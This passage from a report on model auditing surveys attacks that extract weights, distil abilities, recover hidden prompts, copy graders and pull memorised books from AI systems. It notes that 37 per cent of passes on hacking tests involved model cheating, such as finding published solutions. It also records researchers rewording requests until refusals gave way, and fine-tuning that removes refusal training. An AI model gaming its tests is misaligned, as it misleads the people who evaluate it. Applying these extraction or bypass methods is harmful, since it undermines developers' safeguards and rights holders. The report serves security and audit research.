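The last network reads images of handwritten digits. In all three cases the outsider saw the network's raw numerical output. Extraction is harder when the outsider sees only the predicted label. For the attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), the number of queries needed doubles with every added neuron. According to Abad, Carlet and colleagues in *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), later work removed this exponential growth by following the boundary between two predicted labels, which bends whenever a neuron switches on or off.

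### Which obstacles protect production models

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why ReLU attacks fail on production language models. These models take tokens as input, use other activation functions, contain attention and other components that the attacks can't handle, are far larger, and return numbers of limited precision. Work published in 2026 has weakened most of these obstacles, but only for isolated parts of a model.

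Most language models use smooth activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, which curve rather than bend sharply. A neuron's output curves only when the input moves along the direction of its weights. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) measured this curvature in small image models and used it to attack the feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. With 8,193 queries to a block, they recovered its weight directions with an average similarity of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. They then fitted the remaining weights with further queries. With the copied block in place, the image model gave the same top answer as the original more than 92 per cent of the time.

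Many newer language models use gated blocks, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums together. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) reports extracting such blocks from three open models. For six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, the typical error in the copy's output was below 0.001 per cent. Three of these layers took about 28 million queries each, or roughly four per recovered weight. The typical error was 0.5 per cent for a Gemma block with 24 million weights, twenty times the size of the largest network in the 2023 paper.

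An attention head gives each token a score, turns the scores into shares with softmax, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the tokens' values. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that simple queries can recover a single head's weights. If the input is one token, its share is 1, so the output depends only on the weights that produce the values. With two tokens, softmax reduces to the logistic function, so each query gives one linear equation for the score weights, as in logistic regression. For token vectors of length $d$, this takes $d^2 + d$ queries, one per weight.

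Real layers add up the outputs of many heads. If two heads always assign the same shares, it is mathematically impossible to separate them with queries. This doesn't protect the developer, because one merged head produces the same output. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives a method for recovering the merged heads with $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries, where $H$ is the number of heads and $d$ is the vector length. With 32 heads and a vector length of 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries. The main proof covers one attention layer with exact outputs, which is far from a full model with dozens of layers.

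The attacks used about one query per weight for a single attention head, four for many heads and for the Qwen blocks, and 150 for the digit-reading network. If a ratio of 150 held for a model with 7 billion weights, the attack would take about a trillion queries, which would be expensive and easy to notice, but not impossible. If the interface returns only text, there is also a firm lower limit on how many tokens an attacker needs. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so if the weights take 16 bits each and can't be compressed, copying all 7 billion exactly requires at least 7.5 billion tokens of answers. Zhao and colleagues judged in 2025 that complete recovery was still impractical for models with billions of weights.

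**Precision.** Low precision makes a copy of a network worse but doesn't prevent copying. Measuring a bend means subtracting nearly equal numbers, so rounding can erase the result. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time ReLU attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and don't work on the paper's target, a larger image network that uses 16-bit numbers. Abad and colleagues reduced the error by combining all of a network's outputs, which helped most clearly at 32 bits. A larger step also helps, because it makes the difference bigger than the rounding error. Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding the outputs or adding noise greatly reduced recovery until they adjusted the step, which brought the average similarity back above 0.9. When Shi and Fu ran their target blocks at ordinary precision, the typical output error rose to between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent, and no copy matched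 every stored weight.

The remaining obstacle is that a text interface accepts only tokens. All the attacks on smooth blocks and attention feed in chosen vectors and make tiny changes to them. A user can only swap one token for another, which changes the input by a large amount, and every layer before the target then transforms the input in ways the user can't see. Shi and Fu say that working out one block's response from a model's final output remains unsolved. Nobody has proved it impossible. An audit interface that accepted arbitrary vectors in place of tokens would remove part of this protection.

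### Learning to predict without the weights

An outsider limited to text may still be able to learn what a model does. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, study a learner who sends the beginning of a text and receives a random continuation. They call a model rank $S$ if, at every position, $S$ numbers summarise the text so far well enough that the probability of every possible continuation is a weighted sum of them.

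Suppose a model has rank 2, and the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 after one reference text and 0.1 after another. If that probability is 0.5 after a third text of the same length, the distribution of the third text's continuations must be an equal mixture of the two references' distributions, however long the continuations are. The learner therefore only needs to study a few reference texts at each position and learn how the mixture changes with each new token.

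Let $O$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $T$ the length of the text and $\eta$ the permitted error. Liu and Moitra prove that an algorithm can learn any model of rank $S$ with a number of queries and a running time polynomial in $S$, $O$, $T$ and $1/\eta$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the learned model gives every set of texts a probability within $\eta$ of the original's. Small errors in the mixture would normally grow with each token, so the algorithm corrects them at every step.

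The result is a predictor equivalent to the original, but without its layers or weights. Real language models don't fit the theorem exactly, because softmax breaks the weighted-sum structure. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, therefore looked for the same structure in logits, and found that a low-rank table approximates the logits of many open models well. They could also continue a prompt on the open model OLMo-1b by querying it only with unrelated or nonsensical prompts and combining the results. Their efficient algorithm for learning a model from its logits is guaranteed to work only if the model has exactly low rank. In real models, the approximation error shrinks gradually as the rank grows and does not vanish at a small rank. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be slow when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.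 For a commercial model, training a copy on its answers is more practical.

### What activations and gradients add

Activations can show the input and output of each layer, which a text interface hides. In the toy model from the previous section, the scores alone left the matrix $\mathbf{G}$ unknown. Suppose the auditor also sees the hidden vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) for the first two prompts. Token D's scores were 5 and −1, so its row $(a, b)$ satisfies $3a + b = 5$ and $a + 3b = -1$, which gives (2, −1). For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, an auditor with 4,096 linearly independent hidden vectors and their scores could recover the whole output matrix, with no unknown $\mathbf{G}$.

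The same reasoning applies deeper in the network, although it rests on equations here, not on an experiment with a full language model. If an interface returns the activations between layers, an auditor can fit each layer separately, so errors in one layer don't carry over to the next. A model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers has about 220 million weights per layer. Each token supplies 4,096 output values per layer, so the auditor would need at least 53,000 tokens, which a few dozen long answers could provide. In practice the auditor would need more, because ordinary text doesn't activate every neuron equally and the auditor doesn't choose the inputs to each layer. Shi and Fu's results show that fitting a single block is feasible when one can choose its inputs.

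Access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee that its neurons can be recovered. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their extraction method gradients, activations and some of the target's weights. It still recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest test network when that network used ReLU. When the network used Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, the method recovered between 51 and 57 neurons in that layer.

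Gradients make some attacks simpler. The gradient of a token's score with respect to the last hidden vector is that token's row of the output matrix, so an interface that returns this gradient reveals the row. A gradient with respect to the input gives the slope of the network's output in every direction at once, without the subtraction that makes rounding a problem. Carlini and colleagues credit Milli and others with showing in 2019 that gradients are enough to copy a two-layer ReLU network almost bit for bit.

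### Timing and hidden prompts

Computers also leak information through the time their calculations take, the power they use and the electromagnetic radiation they emit. Carlini and colleagues excluded such effects from their attack but cite a 2020 result by Wei and others in which an attacker running on the same server recovered the sizes of all hidden layers. Of these effects, a remote auditor can measure only response times, which also depend on how busy the service is. An inspector allowed near the hardware could measure more, so rules for on-site inspections need to cover measuring equipment as well as queries.

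Probabilities can also reveal text that a developer has placed in front of a user's question, such as a system prompt with confidential instructions. Each hidden vector depends on the whole prompt, and logprobs reveal that vector up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used answers to 2 million known prompts to train a second model to reconstruct prompts from the logprobs of many successive tokens. When tested on new, ordinary prompts to Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51 per cent word for word, compared with 23 per cent for the best earlier method. For a set of coding prompts, the figures were 60 and 17 per cent. On Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered 33 per cent of ordinary prompts exactly.

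Like the identity checks in the previous section, the method needs only slightly more logprobs per token than the model has hidden dimensions. An auditor could use it to check whether the developer had added instructions to a model under test, and a rival could use it to copy those instructions.

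## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

Distillation trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), which avoids the obstacles that protect a model's inner layers. Developers do this openly with their own models to make cheaper versions. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions with open weights. Someone copying a model can target a particular skill by choosing what to ask and how often.

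### Training a student on a teacher's answers

The copier collects the teacher's answers to a set of prompts and throws out the bad ones. The student then reads each prompt with the teacher's answer, and training adjusts its weights so that the teacher's words become more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

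If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. Once that probability rises to 0.5, the token adds 0.7. The copier needs only the text of the teacher's answer to compute the sum, because the probabilities in the formula are the student's own.

The copier measures success by testing the student on new questions and calculating how much of the accuracy gap between student and teacher has closed. If the teacher solves 80 per cent of the questions, and the student solved 40 per cent before training and 70 per cent afterwards, training has closed three quarters of the gap. Because this measures only accuracy, a student can close the gap without giving the same answers as the teacher.

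Distillation needs far less text than an exact copy of 7 billion weights, which would take at least 7.5 billion tokens. The student is usually a trained model that already knows languages and many facts, and it only has to perform well on the tasks the copier cares about. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two open teachers answer questions from public tests in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. They asked again when an answer was wrong and kept only correct ones, about 283,000 from each teacher. The larger teacher, a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, produced an average of about 7,100 characters of reasoning per answer. At four characters per token, that is about 500 million tokens, which would cost $500 at $1 per million.

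The result depends heavily on the student. After training on the Qwen teacher's full reasoning, a student with 9 billion weights answered 87 per cent of the test questions correctly, and one with 0.8 billion answered 53 per cent. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power is available for training.

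### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

The final answer to a four-option question is a single letter, which carries at most two bits of information, while a reasoning trace contains steps that a student model can learn to use on other questions. Griot and colleagues measured the difference by training the same students on full traces, on traces that another model had shortened to about a seventh of their length, and on answers alone. The table gives the percentage of test questions each student answered correctly after LoRA training, with the Qwen model as teacher.

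| Student | Full traces | Shortened traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 9 billion weights | 86.2 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 65.7 | 62.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen, 0.8 billion weights | 52.8 | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Training on full traces gave the best results in every combination of teacher, student and training method. When the researchers retrained all the students' weights using only answers, instead of using LoRA, the 9-billion-weight student's score fell to 55 per cent and it almost always kept writing until it reached the length limit. The smallest student got nearly everything wrong.

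Shortened traces kept up to 96 per cent of the accuracy, so a good summary gives away most of what a full trace would. However, the model that shortened the traces had the full text and instructions to preserve the essential steps, while a developer who writes summaries for customers can leave steps out. Length alone didn't explain the benefit, because the smaller students usually did worse with original traces cut off at the shortened length than with the rewritten versions.

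OpenAI shows its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment on how well this protects a model's abilities from being copied. One of OpenAI's top-level Astra models did programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries and the other on the full reasoning traces. Both students also received a little reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for correct results. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives the students' percentage scores on two cybersecurity tests.

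| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in programs such as web browsers. The teacher had done only programming and defensive work, yet its traces made the student better at attack. OpenAI concluded that large numbers of full traces can pass on skills beyond the original tasks, even if those tasks were authorised.

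These scores come from runs in which the students could use up to about 520,000 tokens of reasoning, by a weighted count. With a limit of about 16,000, the order reversed on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0 and the other 13.6. The other student probably ran out of tokens because it had learned to reason at length. Griot and colleagues similarly found that their students trained on full traces hit the length limit on up to 15 per cent of questions.

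Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that hiding traces helps much. They argue that a realistic copier would keep training the student after distillation. In their experiments, once the student had this further training, data that anyone could easily get from current interfaces improved its reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. OpenAI's figures partly fit this. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on full traces scored nine times as high on SEC-bench Pro as the student trained without them, but afterwards it scored only a quarter higher. OpenAI applied only a little reinforcement learning, and more might have closed the rest of the gap. It also used a single starting student, and it plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods. Full traces at least save a copier some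 of the computing power that reinforcement learning would take.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through a total of over 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities that Anthropic believes it wanted |
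|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording replies on politically sensitive topics |

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with high confidence, but its public account gives totals and conclusions without the underlying records. Anthropic also wrote that the companies' rapid progress depended in significant part on abilities taken from American models, but it did not estimate how good their models would have been without them.

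Other reports give smaller numbers. Google described one campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, covers an attempt to extract protected reasoning that began in the first week of July. OpenAI wrote that the operators did not break its encryption or directly access stored conversations. According to 日本時事新聞, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, a figure that includes failed attempts. OpenAI linked the core of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Developers have since tightened their defences, and Anthropic's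 *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent.

The American government made the broadest accusation in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to their joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation (2026), the six companies had taken billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

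The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out early that year. Answers from the two American models could only have helped train later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The accused companies have said little about most of this. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot did respond in July to outside speculation about its new Kimi K3 model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to a new architecture. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology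 policy, accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, joked in reply that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, noting that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot trained K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, from scratch on Fable's answers. They don't rule out using such answers in a last stage of training, because that stage is much shorter. The three agencies later repeated the claim that Moonshot had used Fable data for K3. Even one of K3's critics, Dean Ball of OpenAI, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance, according to 李. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) interviews researchers who saw a lack of evidence for the accusation.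 The Chinese government also rejected it, saying that the country's AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

### How audit volumes compare

Published evaluations by outsiders are much smaller than these campaigns. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three versions of the instructions, producing 1,518 transcripts, or 69 per model. The simulated discrimination audits of Goyal and colleagues used at most 100 queries per estimate. Standard question sets are larger. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the test part of GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems. An auditor who ran all ten question sets that Griot and colleagues used to test similar abilities would collect 12,418 answers.

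| Activity | Volume per model or campaign |
|---|---|
| Hacking evaluation by Kouremetis | 69 transcripts |
| Ten standard question sets, run once | 12,418 answers |
| Campaign against Gemini | Over 100,000 requests |
| DeepSeek's campaign, according to Anthropic | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Training set of Griot and colleagues | About 283,000 answers |
| MiniMax's campaign, according to Anthropic | Over 13 million exchanges |

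MiniMax's campaign was about a thousand times as large as the ten question sets, but DeepSeek's was only about twelve times as large. An auditor who asked every question twelve times, to measure how often the model fails, would send about as many requests as DeepSeek did. The auditor's transcripts would still be less useful for training, because they would cover far fewer different questions.

The rows of the table also use different units, since one transcript of a hacking test can contain many steps, each of which Anthropic would count as an exchange. Counting tokens narrows the difference further. The students in OpenAI's experiment could use up to 520,000 tokens of reasoning on a task. If an auditor ran 2,000 tasks with that limit and the model used all of it, the transcripts would contain roughly a billion tokens. That is in the range of the "billions of tokens" that the three agencies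 say Z.AI took from GPT-5.5.

### When an audit transcript would make a good training set

If a model is already on sale, an auditor who sends ordinary questions learns nothing that a paying customer couldn't. The developer loses more when the auditor receives something customers can't buy, and then a small transcript can be valuable.

MiniMax's quick switch to a newer model suggests that copiers value the newest model most. An auditor may have access to an unreleased model weeks before anyone else.

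Auditors who test for dangerous abilities may also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Their transcripts then contain answers that customers can't get, even with many accounts. Anthropic and the American agencies worry that distilled models lose the teacher's safeguards. Here the teacher has none, so a student trained on its answers would learn to comply with the same requests. Some answers may be dangerous enough that a few dozen would matter even if nobody trained a model on them.

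OpenAI also withholds full reasoning traces from its customers. Because of the transfer from defensive tasks to ExploitBench, a developer can't make traces safe to share just by limiting an audit to harmless tasks. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to withholding traces, saying that a trace is often the first sign that an autonomous system is going astray, and auditors look for this kind of sign.

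An audit log also saves a copier from having to check answers, because it usually records which ones passed. Griot and colleagues had to check every answer and ask again when it was wrong. But Kouremetis found that 37 per cent of passes in the hacking tests involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Under the basic instructions, the average model honestly solved only 26 per cent of the tasks, or about six, which is far too few for a training set. A student model trained on all the passes would also learn to cheat.

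### Copying a model's judgement

A model's ability to grade other models' work is easier to copy than its ability to do the work. Reinforcement learning needs something to score each attempt, and a copied grader can score millions of attempts without further queries to the original. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude this way, asking it to grade answers against written criteria.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGESTEALER*, copied graders using only their scores. They noticed that when a good grader compares two answers directly, it usually prefers the one it scored higher. In their tests, comparisons worked out from scores agreed with the grader's direct comparisons 89 per cent of the time on average. So after a grader has scored five answers to the same question, the copier can work out ten comparisons and a full ranking without asking again. When choosing which answers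 to have scored, the method favours those that differ from answers already scored, that leave the current copy uncertain, or that may reveal a bias in the grader.

The researchers tried this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two open models and one model built only for grading, with budgets of about 300 and about 2,000 queries. Their best copies were 73 per cent accurate on scores, 87 per cent on comparisons between two answers and 72 per cent on rankings. Random guessing would get about half of the comparisons right. The graders' own scores and comparisons agreed 89 per cent of the time, so a copier who sees only scores may not be able to do much better than 87 per cent on comparisons.

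These budgets are well within the range of an ordinary audit. An auditor might ask a model to score a few thousand essays to find out whether it marks down some groups of writers, or might test the grader that a developer used in training to learn what behaviour it rewarded. Either log would contain the same kind of data that Sun and colleagues collected, although their method chose inputs to teach the copy as much as possible, so an auditor's essays would probably teach it less. Since 20 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's terms of use have banned customers from using its models to score, rank or select data for building a competing model, including on someone else's behalf.

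## Training text that models reproduce when queried

A few hundred answers can be enough to recover most of a book from a model's training data, while training a student model takes hundreds of thousands.

### Why models memorise some passages

A model has memorised a passage if it gives the passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised passage. Models memorise some text that nobody can extract in practice.

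Each time a model trains on a passage, it becomes slightly more likely to produce that passage. If the passage occurs only once, training on other texts can undo most of the effect. If the same speech appears on thousands of web pages, training reinforces its words thousands of times. A larger model also has more room to store exact wording alongside general patterns of language. According to *Memorization* (2025), memorisation grows with model size, repetition in the data and prompt length. The paper compared how well Llama models rebuilt old books with the books' number of Goodreads ratings, using popularity as a stand-in for repetition, and concluded that popularity affects memorisation. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) adds that memorisation can also rise with the size of the training set.

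In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 open models and saw the effect of repetition. The seven largest models had all memorised the same famous passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which many websites quote. Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, still reproduced Bible verses and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama that one of the books quotes. The researchers write that nobody fully understands why a model memorises some passages and not others.

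Models can also reproduce rare text. Zhao and colleagues report that models disproportionately memorise unusually formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) trained a small model on emails from the energy company Enron. They found it easy to extract both repetitive passages, like form letters, and passages so distinctive that only a few continuations fitted once the beginning was known. They warn that removing near-duplicates too aggressively may make the remaining passages more distinctive, and so easier to extract.

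### How to measure extraction

To measure extraction, an auditor needs a set of protected texts, a rule for what counts as a match, and the probability that the interface outputs a match under its sampling settings.

The standard test takes 100 tokens of protected text, prompts the model with the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50. An auditor who can see probabilities doesn't need to sample any answers. The software runs the whole passage $z$ through the model once, and the auditor multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens:

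$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90 per cent, $p_z$ is about 0.5 per cent, so the passage should appear about once in 190 tries. The probability that it appears at least once in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p_z)^n$. In the study of 200 books, a passage counted as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1 per cent, or once in 1,000 tries. That requires a typical probability of about 87 per cent per token.

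Whether a model reproduces a passage depends on the sampling settings. If the software draws each token from the 40 most likely, a passage containing a token ranked below 40th can never appear. If it always picks the most likely token, the passage appears either every time or never. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B always picked the most likely token, it continued a passage from the novel with small errors, so a test for exact matches would have recorded no extraction. When it drew from the 40 most likely tokens, it had a 14 per cent chance of producing the exact continuation.

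The measured probability of extraction also depends on whether near-matches count. Counting two near-matches to the *Gatsby* passage, including the one with small errors, raises the probability from 14 to 36 per cent. For Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, accepting near-matches raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. A passage has far too many near-matches to add up one by one, and estimating a low probability reliably by sampling can take about 100,000 answers per passage. Searching for the likeliest continuations and adding up the probabilities of those that match gives a lower bound with about as much computation as generating 20 answers.

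Rules that accept short matches have the opposite problem, because a good model can guess common phrases it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens by testing OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.5 per cent of the training passages, but also about 1.8 per cent of the later ones, so good guesses could explain about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 per cent and at most 0.04 per cent. The usual minimum in this field is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

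### Books recovered from open models

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts unrelated to that text. They couldn't see OpenAI's training data, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, about two pages of a novel.

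In the 2025 study of open models, the researchers moved a 100-token window through whole books, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would complete each window. They then measured how much of each book fell within at least one completion above a chosen probability.

| Model | Book | Covered at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
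| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, yet it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. An auditor who reports only an average could therefore miss a book that the model can reproduce almost in full. Model size alone doesn't predict how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies had memorised about 4 and 6 per cent. All three had trained on Books3, which includes both novels.

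Longer prompts brought out more text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. The researchers also got the model to write out the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words, and the result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They could do this because they had the model's weights and could choose a method that tracks several likely continuations at once, which commercial interfaces don't offer.

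The test was checked for false alarms on four books published after Llama's training ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage in these books came close to the threshold.

Much of what a model has memorised is out of a black-box auditor's reach. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a recent novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any newly written passage in the recent novel. By this test the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. The least probable memorised passages would each take about $3\times10^{21}$ tries to extract. At a thousand queries a second, that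 would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such passages may still matter to a court deciding whether the weights contain a copy of the book.

### Books recovered from production models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial chat models. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more until it refused, finished or reached the query limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to send many altered versions of the request before one worked. They counted only passages of at least 100 matching words in the right order, allowing small gaps. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

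| Model | Share of the book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of these requests | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most attempts on other books recovered less than 10 per cent of the text, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94 per cent of four books, two of them still in copyright. As a check, the researchers tried the procedure on a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and it failed at the first step.

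GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. This doesn't rule out that it had memorised more, because it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. The researchers told the four companies about their results in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Some audits let the auditor fine-tune the model, which can remove the training that makes it refuse. Javier Rando, one of Cooper's co-authors, used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to extract pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) claimed that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85 or 90 per cent of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure. It included any run of five matching words, anywhere in the book, across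 100 answers per excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases from the names and events in them. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that the model had memorised 20 to 51 per cent of the book, although no single answer matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

Cooper accepts the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as real extraction, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a great deal of memorised text. The evidence lacks the test that would settle the size of the effect, which is to run the same procedure on books the models had never seen. Cooper also co-authored the book studies described above, so much of the evidence on this subject comes from one circle of researchers.

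### How visible probabilities change the risk

All the measurements so far use particular sampling settings, but a user may be able to choose settings that extract text more effectively. Liu and colleagues therefore define risk by how many tries the best possible attacker would need. An interface is $(l,b)$-inextractable for a protected set if extracting any passage of $l$ tokens from the set takes at least $2^b$ tries on average. If the passage that is easiest to extract has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing on each try, $b$ is 10.

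The estimate of $b$ assumes a user who already knows the passage, can change the sampling settings and sees the probabilities of the $m$ most likely tokens at each step. If the correct token ranks third, the user can limit sampling to the top three tokens and make them equally likely, which gives the correct one a probability of 1/3. No setting can do better, because two other tokens are always at least as likely. In general, a token of rank $r$ gets a probability of $1/r$ if it is on the visible list, and otherwise the estimate uses the model's own probability.

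A model might give the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, and rank them first, third and first.

| Visible probabilities ($m$) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Whole passage | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 33 |
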